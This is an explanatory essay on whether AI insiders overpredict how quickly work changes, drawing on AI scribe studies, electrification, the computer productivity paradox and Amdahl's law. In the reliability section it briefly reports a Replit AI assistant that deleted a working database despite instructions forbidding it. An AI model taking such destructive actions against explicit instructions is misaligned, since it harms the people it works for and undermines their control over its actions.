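# Do people who see AI capability jumps firsthand overpredict how fast work changes?

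## What is the difference between what AI can do and what work it changes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects work in several steps, which can be years apart. An AI system has a *capability* when it can do a task under suitable conditions. *Adoption* is when a person or firm starts to use the system. *Diffusion* is its spread through an economy, which depends on both how many people use it and how much they use it. People who build AI or adopt new tools early have a reputation for ignoring the time between these steps and predicting that a job will soon disappear because they have watched a model do it. Whether they deserve that reputation is an open question, and an essay set off a very large public argument about it in February 2026.

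Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published the essay "Something Big Is Happening" on a personal blog on February 9, according to Losey in *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model four days earlier. The essay has since been viewed more than 80 million times, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. In a shortened version published in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) described telling an AI system in plain English what app to build, leaving the computer for four hours, and coming back to find the app finished. The system had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and fixed what did not work. A couple of months earlier Shumer had still been guiding and correcting it, but now wrote, "I am no longer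 needed for the actual technical work of my job."

The essay then predicted that people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service would go through what programmers had just gone through. Shumer reported that the people building AI expected this in one to five years. The full essay went further than Fortune's text. *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a line from it in which Shumer says "less" than that is more likely. Shumer also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as predicting that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) quotes slightly softer wording from Amodei, that AI "could displace" half of those jobs in that time.

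Shumer distinguishes what AI can do from its effects. Shumer writes that the capability for massive disruption might arrive by the end of 2026, but "It'll take some time to ripple through the economy". The essay never specifies how much time, though its advice to build up savings and be wary of new debt makes most sense if it takes a few years.

### What the critics granted and what they denied

Most of the critics accepted much of what Shumer had seen. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but objected to nearly everything Shumer concluded from that, especially his comparison with the start of the Covid pandemic. Even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the essay "weaponized hype", conceded that something had changed and that users could now leave the newest systems to run with less supervision.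 But Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, found no data to support Shumer's report that the finished apps were usually perfect. Shumer also relied on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, without mentioning that METR counts a model as able to do a task when it succeeds half the time.

AI's progress in programming may not carry over to other work. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage and still expects AI to transform knowledge work by 2029, pointed out that software can be tested automatically. When code fails to compile or fails a test, an AI system can find its mistake and try again. Legal arguments and treatment plans have no equivalent check. When OpenAI had professionals judge AI output on realistic tasks from their own fields, in a test called GDPval, the experts agreed with one another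 only about 71% of the time. A firm that cannot check work automatically has to pay someone to check it. Kahn also noticed that the keenest believers were developers working alone or at young companies built around AI, with no old computer systems to connect to and few compliance rules to satisfy.

Another reply, *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, distinguishes capability from deployment. Before a firm hands work to AI, someone has to sign off on it, accept liability, change the workflow, retrain staff and persuade doubtful clients, none of which benchmarks measure.

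Better models can resolve Marcus's complaint about reliability, which concerned the models of February 2026. But someone would still need to accept liability even if the model never made a mistake.

Programming, the trade from which Shumer generalised, offers some evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the work before and after writing code, which is deciding what to build and being accountable for what is released. A release may contain more than it used to, so the 30% could understate the gain, but it is still far below the eightfold increase in code.

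### From a capability to an economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor had already given the general form of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. A general-purpose technology, meaning one like electricity that most industries use and that prompts further inventions, has its impact when people turn better methods into applications and those applications spread through the productive parts of the economy. An improvement in the methods alone changes little. In a talk on the same work, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, paired each stage with its own kind of measurement. Separating the reorganisation of work from its economic results gives five stages:

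| Stage | What happens | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do the task under suitable conditions | Benchmarks and simulations |
| Product | A developer turns the capability into a tool that works in an ordinary setting | Controlled trials against usual practice |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the tool, a little or a lot | Usage surveys and logs |
| Reorganised work | Employers change schedules, roles and rules around the tool | Before-and-after records from workplaces |
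| Jobs and output | Employment, pay, prices and production move | Economic statistics |

Doctors' notes are a good example because researchers have studied nearly every stage. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type.

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated primary care visits, AI scribes cut note-writing time by 69.1% and reduced its share of the visit from 36.3% to 11.2%.

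Companies then turned the capability into products, and Lukac and colleagues tested two of them in a 2025 trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of the two scribes or to their usual practice. Doctors using one scribe, Nabla, cut their time on each note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes, while the comparison group cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The tool therefore seems to have saved about 23 seconds a note, or roughly 9%.

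Adoption was still fast. The big suppliers of medical record software built scribes into their systems, and one large health organisation counted more than 7,000 physicians using them in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*. But some adopters use scribes only lightly, which those totals don't show. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* (EHR stands for electronic health record) describes a study in which Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. Only 577 of the adopters used it for half or more of their notes, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Another 780 used it for fewer than half, and the researchers could not tell for the rest.

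A clinic could reorganise around an AI scribe by shortening its appointments or booking more of them. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for these changes in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, which compared 125 users with 478 similar non-users. The users spent less time on notes, but the length of their appointments and their monthly number of visits stayed the same.

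In the larger study, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw 0.49 more patients a week, according to the review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. An increase of half a visit a week is very hard to see in national statistics on health spending or employment. Lukac and colleagues want longer studies of the quality and cost of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

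The results range from a 69% saving in the simulation to half an extra visit a week. The studies used different products, doctors and measures, so these figures don't show a single effect shrinking. Extra visits also don't capture every benefit, since doctors in the randomised trial reported better well-being with either scribe. Still, nobody could have forecast the half visit from the simulation alone.

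Counting users can mislead in the same way. Narayanan compared an early estimate that about 40% of US adults used generative AI with another that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Most ChatGPT users were also slow to change their habits when a better tool became available. In a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan cited figures from OpenAI's chief executive on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. About a year after these models first came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day.

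In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas sorts research along the same divide, with controlled studies of particular tasks and jobs on one side and aggregate statistics on the other. As Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate in June, gains on single tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages.

AI can do a task better than a person without making the person redundant. In a passage quoted in Daigle's *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, the essayist David Oks argues that what matters is whether adding a human to the process still improves the result. One reply, *Why I'm worried about job loss*, accepts this framework but doubts that most workers have the judgement and inside knowledge to keep improving the result, so the two sides could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about employment.

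### The claim and its rivals

Amodei is an insider, someone who works at an organisation that develops frontier AI and sees new models early. Shumer is an early adopter, someone outside those organisations who starts using a new tool well before most people in the same line of work. The charge against both groups is that they forecast AI's effects on jobs and output from what they have seen it do, and so expect those effects too soon.

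In Tawil's analysis, a forecast of mass job loss depends on three conditions. AI must become able to do most white-collar tasks, employers must adopt it quickly and cut staff, and new jobs must fail to make up the difference. Watching a model build an app provides evidence mainly about the first condition. If each condition has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 34%.

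A fair test of whether people who see AI advances firsthand overpredict how fast work changes should focus on cases where the AI could do the work but the work did not change on schedule. If a forecast fails because the AI never became good enough, the forecaster misjudged the technology instead. The test should also include outsiders, because if they overpredict just as badly, being close to the technology is not the cause. Shumer's forecast cannot count either way yet, since five years from February 2026 runs to early 2031.

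Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, a long-time president of the Institute for the Future, holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Its origin is unclear. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the wording to 1978 and cites a similar "modern maxim" that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider published in 1965. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara, guessed in a note to Ridley that the law first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley reports this guess and adds that people often credit the law to Arthur C. Clarke.

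Amara's law supports the claim less than its popularity suggests. It gives no dates, so almost any history can be made to fit it, and it is about people in general. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) does attribute the error to technologists in particular, arguing that they look at the technology and overlook the economic system it has to enter. But it relies on well-chosen cases and doesn't compare technologists with other forecasters.

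Insiders may seem overconfident for other reasons. One is that they may know more about upcoming models, in which case outsiders who expect slower progress are wrong. This explanation fits Amodei better than Shumer, who mostly builds on other companies' models. But even Amodei would have an advantage only in forecasting capability, with little insight into how quickly a hospital or an insurer will change its procedures.

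People who see AI advances firsthand may also be right about their own workplace. "We're not making predictions," Shumer wrote, saying that tech workers were describing what had already happened to them. That may well be true of a founder with a small company, but Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* calls such a person "about the least representative user on earth". The mistake would then be to treat an unusual workplace as typical, which a farmer or dentist with an unusual practice could do just as easily.

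Insiders may also have a financial motive to predict rapid change. Shumer runs an AI company, and Pavón points out that its valuation rises when people feel urgency about AI, but that this "doesn't make him wrong". If insiders overpredict to promote their companies, their public forecasts should be bolder than the ones they give anonymously or bet on.

Or the pattern may reflect which predictions people remember. Ridley recalls the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. Krugman expected too little change, and people still quote the prediction because it was so wrong. People have little reason to repeat forecasts that came roughly true, so a collection of famous failures can't show whether people more often predict too much change or too little. We would need a full list of dated predictions,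 including the accurate ones, to find out.

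## How long did electricity and computers take to change work?

People who expect a long delay between an AI capability and its economic effects usually point to electricity and computers. Factory owners began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not grow quickly until after the First World War. Computers spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s while growth in output per hour slowed. The economist Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" compares the two cases (a dynamo is an electric generator). *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's observation that 1900 was as long after Edison's light bulb as 1990 was after the first microprocessor. In 1900 about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

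### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineering journals of the period to reconstruct how factories changed. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines by turning long metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor. Leather belts linked these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole network turned all day, however many machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts.

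Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison began selling electric power. At first most put a motor where the steam engine had been. This made sense for small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel, but in large plants steam usually remained cheaper. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. A shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

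In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. With this "group drive", a manager could switch off one department while the others kept running, and architects had more freedom to design the building. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts from a central shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of the cost of the product.

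The third arrangement, "unit drive", put a motor on each machine and removed the shafting. It usually cost more to install, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) points out that owners of new plants could also build on a single storey with lighter walls, and that materials moved through these plants faster and more reliably.

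F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said in 1901 that factories often raised output by 20–30% or more after switching to electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising manufacturers' reports at technical meetings, where those with disappointing results were less likely to speak, so the average factory probably gained less. Still, leading plants reported large gains about twenty years before similar gains appeared in national figures.

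In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine compiled the horsepower of American factories by source for each census year, along with productivity indexes. Nobody counted how many factories used each kind of drive, so the last column is a rough guide based on Devine's reading of the technical literature.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) | How motors usually drove machines |
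|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 | Through the old line shafts |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 | Line shafts, with group drive in newer plants |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | Mostly in groups |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 | In groups, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | Mostly one motor per machine |

Some of the delay is arithmetic. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after adoption has passed the halfway mark. Suppose that switching to a new method cuts a factory's costs by 30%, and that a tenth of all factories switch in a given year. If they are the first to switch, average costs fall from 100 to 97, or 3%. If half the factories have already switched, average costs fall from 85 to 82, or 3.5%. Adoption also tends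 to be fastest around the halfway mark, so productivity growth peaks a little after it.

But this arithmetic can't explain the American figures. The electric share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points between 1919 and 1929. If every electrified machine had brought the same saving, productivity should have grown by similar amounts in both decades. Instead, output per hour rose by 12% in the first and 72% in the second, while output per unit of capital fell in the first and rose by half in the second. Motors seem to have mattered much more once owners rearranged the factory around them, though the two decades also differed because of the war and changes in the labour market.

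Total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) had grown by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades before 1919. David and Wright found that it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and that growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

### When did the delay begin?

The productivity surge began about 36 years after the first factory motor in 1883, but the motors of 1883 were less capable than those of 1920. Motors of more than one horsepower became reliable only in 1885. Alternating-current motors, which were cheaper and simpler, went on sale in 1892, but operators could not easily vary their speed. In 1901 toolmakers were not generally building machines for direct connection to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products.

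Electricity was also expensive or hard to get for many years. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity on site. Utilities' real prices fell substantially from about 1914, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of that capacity. The delay is about twenty years if measured from Crocker's reports of 1901, but five years or less if measured from the arrival of cheap utility power.

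So part of the 36 years went into finishing the technology, which in AI terms was a delay in capability and in products. Factory owners also had little reason to scrap a working plant, and David attributed much of the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Many owners could change when they built new plants in the investment boom of the 1920s.

The labour market also changed. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50–70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade before. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping their workers longer, which suited electrified plants because a single unreliable worker could disrupt them. On this account, the surge came from electrification and a separate change in the labour market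 happening at the same time.

Britain is a useful comparison because it had the same technology and a different labour market. British factories got cheap power from a national grid later than American ones, but then electrified faster and had about caught up by the end of the 1930s. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Economic historians of Britain also credit electrification for this acceleration, but growth remained far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest this was because American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages and could hire more high school graduates.

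Engineers who worked on electrification generally foresaw its direction, but some expected the change too soon. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that individual motors "will soon be adopted for even very small machines". They became the usual arrangement only after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. David uses the electrical engineers of the early twentieth century as his example of "technological presbyopia", named after the long-sightedness of ageing eyes. People with it see a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles on the way.

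Devine's sources also contain mistakes in the other direction. In the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines. Some bold forecasts also came true quickly. A speaker at an engineering meeting in 1895 expected small electric cranes to transform how materials were handled, and nine years later another engineer called them an "inestimable boon". Remarks at meetings are not a systematic sample of forecasts, so they can illustrate presbyopia but can't show how common it was.

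### Computers and the missing productivity

In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon called this the productivity paradox. According to the official figures David collected, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3% between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8% between 1988 and 1996. Meanwhile, computers' share of the services that businesses got from their equipment rose from about 0.6% in 1979 to 18.4% in 1992.

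One explanation is that statisticians were measuring output badly. They calculate real output by dividing the value of sales by a price index, so if the index overstates inflation, they understate growth. A commission chaired by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David applied a correction of 0.6 to 1.1 points to the period from 1966 to 1989, when total factor productivity had grown by only 0.04% a year. That raises the growth rate to between 0.64% and 1.14%, still below the 1.4% of earlier decades. The correction narrows the gap only if the error began around 1966, since an older error would raise the earlier figures too.

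Output is especially hard to measure in services such as finance, and these sectors grew from about 50% to 60% of the private economy. But that shift explained less than 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. David thought new products were a more promising lead. Prices of new goods tend to fall fastest just after launch, before statisticians add the goods to the price index. Assuming the average American supermarket stocked half of the new products on offer, new products rose from about 9% of its range in 1975 to 46% in 1992. Computers helped firms launch products faster, which may have made the benefits of computers harder to measure.

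A second explanation is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software about 0.7%. Hardware was growing by 17% a year and software by 15%. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its growth rate times its share of income, so together they added 0.26 percentage points a year. That is a good reason not to expect a boom from computers in 1990, but, as David objected, it doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed.

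David preferred a third explanation, that firms had not yet reorganised their work around computers. By the mid-1980s personal computers were replacing the office machines of the 1970s, which were each designed for a single job, such as producing contracts or insurance forms. Personal computers were more flexible and let people produce slides and typeset documents, but they did little to change how a department divided its work. Many firms used them as terminals for their old mainframes. David compares this with group drive, in which owners bought motors but kept much of the shafting. Even a business letter now involved company templates, file servers and backups, which could use up the time the computer saved.

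These explanations are compatible, and David thought each had some truth. Reorganisation is the hardest to test because nobody has a direct measure of how thoroughly a firm has redesigned its work.

In January 2000, David reported that American output per hour was again growing at around 2% a year, and growth averaged close to 3% over the decade to 2004. Anyone who had predicted a recovery in 1990 based on the comparison with electricity would have been right. But the boom was short. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022), a set of slides for a talk, shows that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.2% between 2005 and 2021. By contrast, David and Wright trace a period of high growth from the 1920s into the 1970s. The computer boom may have ended early because the gains ran out, or because firms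 again began investing in things that statisticians don't count.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models that second possibility. A firm that buys a new general-purpose technology also has to train people, redesign its processes and write software. National accounts largely miss these intangible investments, which create something valuable other than buildings or machines. At first, official productivity growth is too low because the accounts include the workers but leave out much of what they are making. Later it is too high because the accounts include the extra output but leave out some of the investment that produced it. Plotted over time, official productivity relative to true productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

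Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years it moves ten workers to retraining staff and redesigning the work, so it makes ten fewer units each year. In the fourth year all 100 workers make goods again and produce 115 units. Suppose four of the extra 15 units are a normal return on the 20 units the firm invested, like the return it might get from a machine.

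| Year | Goods produced | Uncounted investment | Official productivity per worker | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

Official statistics would show productivity falling by 10% and then jumping by 28% in the fourth year, although actual productivity stayed level and then rose by 11%. An economist looking at the second or third year might conclude the technology was useless, and one looking only at the fourth might expect far too much from it.

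Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data and found that total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed, once they counted intangible investment related to computers. An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the difference at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Counting the investment adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, much less than the slowdown. It also raises growth before 2004, so it doesn't turn the slowdown into steady growth. The 2018 version found that AI-related investment had a small but growing effect on measured productivity, using data from before today's language models.

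The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because we should expect them both when firms are making large investments that will pay off later and when the technology isn't worth much. To tell these cases apart, we need separate evidence of the investment, such as what firms spend on training and redesign. The J-curve also doesn't predict when productivity will turn up, since firms can keep investing for a long time.

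### How far the comparison goes

David gave several reasons to think that computers were spreading about as fast as electricity had. Between 1899 and 1914, the horsepower of motors driving factory machines grew 26.2% a year relative to all mechanical power in manufacturing. Between 1979 and 1997, the share of equipment services that came from computers grew 26.4% a year. The match is weaker than it looks because David extended the 1990–1992 trend to get the 1997 figure, and because the computer series counts quality improvements while the motor series counts only horsepower.

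The economist Jack Triplett objected that computing prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the pace of electrification was a poor guide to the pace of computerization. David replied that the price of computer services, including hardware and software, fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, close to the 7.0% annual fall in electricity prices between 1899 and 1948. But he also argued that 1987–1993 should be compared with the same early stage of electrification, about 1892 to 1902, when electricity prices fell by only 1.3% a year, and that comparison supports Triplett's objection. David's better reply was that the price of power was never the main constraint, because factory owners still had to change their buildings, machines and routines.

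David was also cautious about using the comparison to forecast. In 1990 the comparison was a good reason not to give up on computers, but it could not show whether or when a surge would come, because that depended on decisions firms and governments had yet to make.

Even the number of past cases is uncertain. David and Wright discuss a list of general-purpose technologies, drawn up by Richard Lipsey and colleagues, that runs from waterwheels and railways to lasers, the internet and the factory system, but they doubt that history is long enough for so many separate revolutions. A strict definition leaves only a handful of cases, while a looser one adds cases that have less in common with AI. Even among the few, David and Wright's account of the American surge depends on an unusual labour market.

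In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. For each technology and country, they estimated the adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in that country. They inferred the arrival date from the shape of the curve showing how use grew. The average lag was 45 years, but it varied widely between countries and technologies, and newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones.

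That average describes how long inventions took to reach countries around the world, many of them poor, so it is not an estimate of how long an American or British firm takes to adopt something new. It also measures only when a technology arrives, and few people may use it for decades afterwards. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how intensively people use them. Faster arrival is some evidence that AI will reach most countries quickly, but it is not evidence that firms will reorganise around AI any faster.

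Forecasters also need to say whether they mean the use of a technology or its effect on productivity. Someone who predicted in 1900 that electricity would supply half of the power for factory machines within twenty years would have been right, since it reached 53% in 1919. A prediction of a productivity surge within ten years would have been about a decade too early. Workers felt the change before it appeared in the national figures. Around 1910, workers in an electrified machine shop already had cleaner air, better light and fewer belts to mend, while output per unit of capital across American manufacturing was still falling.

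## What delays the use of a tool that can already do the task?

Firms with access to capable AI can have good reasons to wait, just as a factory owner in 1900 could have good reasons to keep a steam engine when working electric motors were available. The tool may not be reliable enough for the job, may lack knowledge that nobody has written down, or may not connect to the firm's other systems. The law may restrict its use, reorganising the work may cost too much, and workers or customers may refuse to use it. Better AI shortens some of these delays but has little effect on others.

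### Reliability and unwritten knowledge

A tool that can do a task once may still not be ready for a job, where it has to work nearly every time and fail in ways people can anticipate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models, released over 24 months, as agents that use software tools. One of its twelve measures is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds a fraction p of the time scores (2p − 1)², so it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An employer can give a person the tasks that the agent always fails, but can't plan around random failures. Over the two years, the agents' accuracy improved a lot but their reliability improved only a little. Newer models may do better.

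Averages also don't show how bad the worst failures are. Most failures by AI agents do little harm, but a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it.

Firms can guard against errors by checking everything, but that uses up much of the time the tool saves. Tawil points out that if a model is right 99 times in 100 and nobody knows which answer is wrong, someone may still have to check all 100. If checking takes 40% as long as doing the work by hand, the work can go at most two and a half times as fast, even if the model answers instantly.

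Drive-through restaurants show how this delay can end. McDonald's began testing an automated order-taker with IBM in 2021 and dropped it in 2024 because of accuracy problems. It is now testing a new one, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot After Its Drive-Thru Bot Became a Viral Nightmare* (2026). Other chains are further along. Taco Bell had voice AI in more than 890 restaurants by July 2026, according to Revell's *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026). At Checkers & Rally's, the AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the share that staff have to take over has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Until staff rarely have to take over, a restaurant still needs someone standing by, so the AI saves little on wages.

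Unwritten knowledge also causes delay, because a very capable tool may still not know how a particular workplace runs. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No team succeeded using only written instructions. The teams that succeeded had talked to or visited people who already had a working laser. Office workers learn much of what they know the same way, during years of apprenticeship. Tawil cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI models can't learn a job like this because, unlike a new employee, they don't keep learning from each day's feedback.

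AI can learn some unwritten knowledge from records of people's work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant trained on past chats. The least experienced agents became about 30% more productive. The chats already contained what the best agents knew. Where a firm keeps no such record, a better model won't help much until someone creates one.

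### Connecting, permitting and reorganising

An AI order-taker needs current data on the menu and on what has run out, and it has to send each order to the till and the kitchen. McDonald's is therefore planning an operating system for its restaurants, called ArchIQ, which will take orders, track stock and weigh bags before customers receive them. The American rollout starts in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), three years after the IBM trial ended. A large company may have its data scattered across dozens of old programs that don't work together. Integration is faster when one supplier can do it for all its customers, which helps explain why AI scribes spread so quickly once the makers of medical record software built them in.

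Liability slows adoption because a firm has to answer for what its AI does. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim the airline's bereavement discount after travelling. When Moffatt went to a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. A bank or hospital using the same kind of tool could face far larger claims. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules also limit which tasks an AI system may perform, however well it performs them.

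A firm that buys a tool still has to decide how to organise the work around it. Autor, Levy and Murnane studied a large bank that introduced digital images of cheques in two of its departments. Managers split the work the computers couldn't do into narrow jobs in one department and combined linked tasks into more complex jobs in the other. The technology worked with either arrangement, so managers had to choose one and then retrain people for it. American factory owners faced a similar choice with electric motors, and many put it off until they built new plants.

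Customers may also prefer the old way. In 1977 Citibank spent $50 million to install cash machines across its branches. At one branch in Queens, most customers preferred to queue for a teller, according to a newspaper report that Oks (2026) cites in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. This reluctance faded because the machines were quicker and open all night. Organised workers can delay a tool for longer. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a contract that restricts it until 2030.

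### The arithmetic of weak links

Any of these obstacles can leave a firm with a *weak link*, a step that AI cannot do or is not allowed to do, and that limits the output of the whole process. If the steps follow one another and AI speeds up a share s of the working time by a factor of k, that share shrinks to s/k, while the rest, 1 − s, takes as long as before. The whole process therefore becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors to a computer.

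Suppose a software team spends 30 hours of a 100-hour project writing code and the rest on meetings, design, testing and review.

| How much faster AI makes coding | Hours on coding | Hours on everything else | Total hours | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 15 | 70 | 85 | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Without limit | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |

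Going from coding twice as fast to ten times as fast saves 12 hours, and going from ten times to infinitely fast saves only three more. A programmer watching the AI write code sees a large improvement at each step, while the customer waiting for the software sees very little after the first. With k = 8, the formula gives a speedup of 1.36, close to the 30% increase in releases on GitHub when AI agents led to eight times as much code. The match is partly luck, since writing eight times as much code isn't the same as coding eight times as fast, and the 30% share of time spent coding is an assumption.

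The formula also assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same. If reviewing the AI's code adds ten hours, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the project only 1.2 times as fast. If there is no added review and AI also makes the other work one and a half times as fast, the project takes about 50 hours, half the original time. A modest speed-up across all the work can save more time than a tenfold speed-up in coding alone.

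The use of AI also depends on whether the steps it can do are next to each other. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and call a run of neighbouring steps done by AI a chain. Suppose AI can do four of the eight steps in handling an insurance claim. A person hands the claim over once if the four steps are consecutive, but four times if they alternate with human steps. A firm may therefore let AI do a step that a person does better, to keep the chain unbroken. The existing pattern of automation fits the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

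### Weak links in a whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same idea to economic growth. In its model, producing anything takes many tasks, and more of one task does little to make up for less of another. For example, extra computing power can't make up for a shortage of nurses. Even with an infinite supply of some tasks, total output stays finite because the scarcest tasks limit it.

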